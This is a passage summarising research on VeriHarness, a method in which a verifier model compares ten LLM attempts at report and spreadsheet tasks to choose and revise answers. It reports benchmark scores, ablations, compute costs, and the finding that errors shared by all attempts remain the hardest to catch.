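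In the paper's illustration, the task is to find a company's revenue. Two attempts use 100 million from a draft report, and a third uses 120 million from the final version. The first investigator checks the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft. All the attempts give the amount in dollars, but the second investigator checks the source and finds that it should be in euros. A majority vote would have got both the amount and the currency wrong.

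The table gives average scores over the five benchmarks, each on its own scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Verifier with access to the files, but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
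| Best of the ten attempts, chosen by the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The verifier had the same weights as the generator, but it had three advantages. It could compare competing attempts to see where an answer was doubtful, which a generator working through one attempt can't do. It also had a narrower task, such as checking whether one figure came from the right document, rather than producing a whole report. Finally, it gathered new evidence by opening a source or recalculating a total. The generator had the same tools but no particular reason to use them on that figure.

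Competing attempts mattered most for choosing between answers. On a set of professional tasks, Opus 4.8's ten attempts disagreed about 775 claims. At least one attempt was right on 74% of these claims, but the most common answer was right on only 47%. VeriHarness's choice scored 6.1 points above the attempts' average when they gave different answers to a task, but only 0.6 points above it when all ten gave the same answer.

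The BOBA-Bench reviewers also had fresh contexts and could run code, but they saw one implementation at a time and had to pass or fail it. VeriHarness could compare ten attempts and improve the average score without deciding whether any was fully correct. The tasks also differ. Many errors in reports and spreadsheets conflict with a source file that the verifier can open, but a coding agent that has misread a request may have no such file to consult.

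Part of the improvement came from 18 sets of instructions that people had written for the verifier, covering common faults such as wrong units or an outdated source. Without them, the average score fell by about 2 points for each model, or roughly a third of the total gain. VeriHarness also needs ten attempts before verification can begin, so it takes much more computation than a single attempt.

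Errors shared by all the attempts remained the hardest to catch. In the professional tasks, all ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of the agreed answers were wrong. The second investigator never rejected a correct agreed claim, so it avoided the false rejections that spoil good work in a retry loop. But in about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step. When Zhang, Han and colleagues let the model write new instructions from graded failures, it learned on two separate benchmarks not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the earlier attempts.
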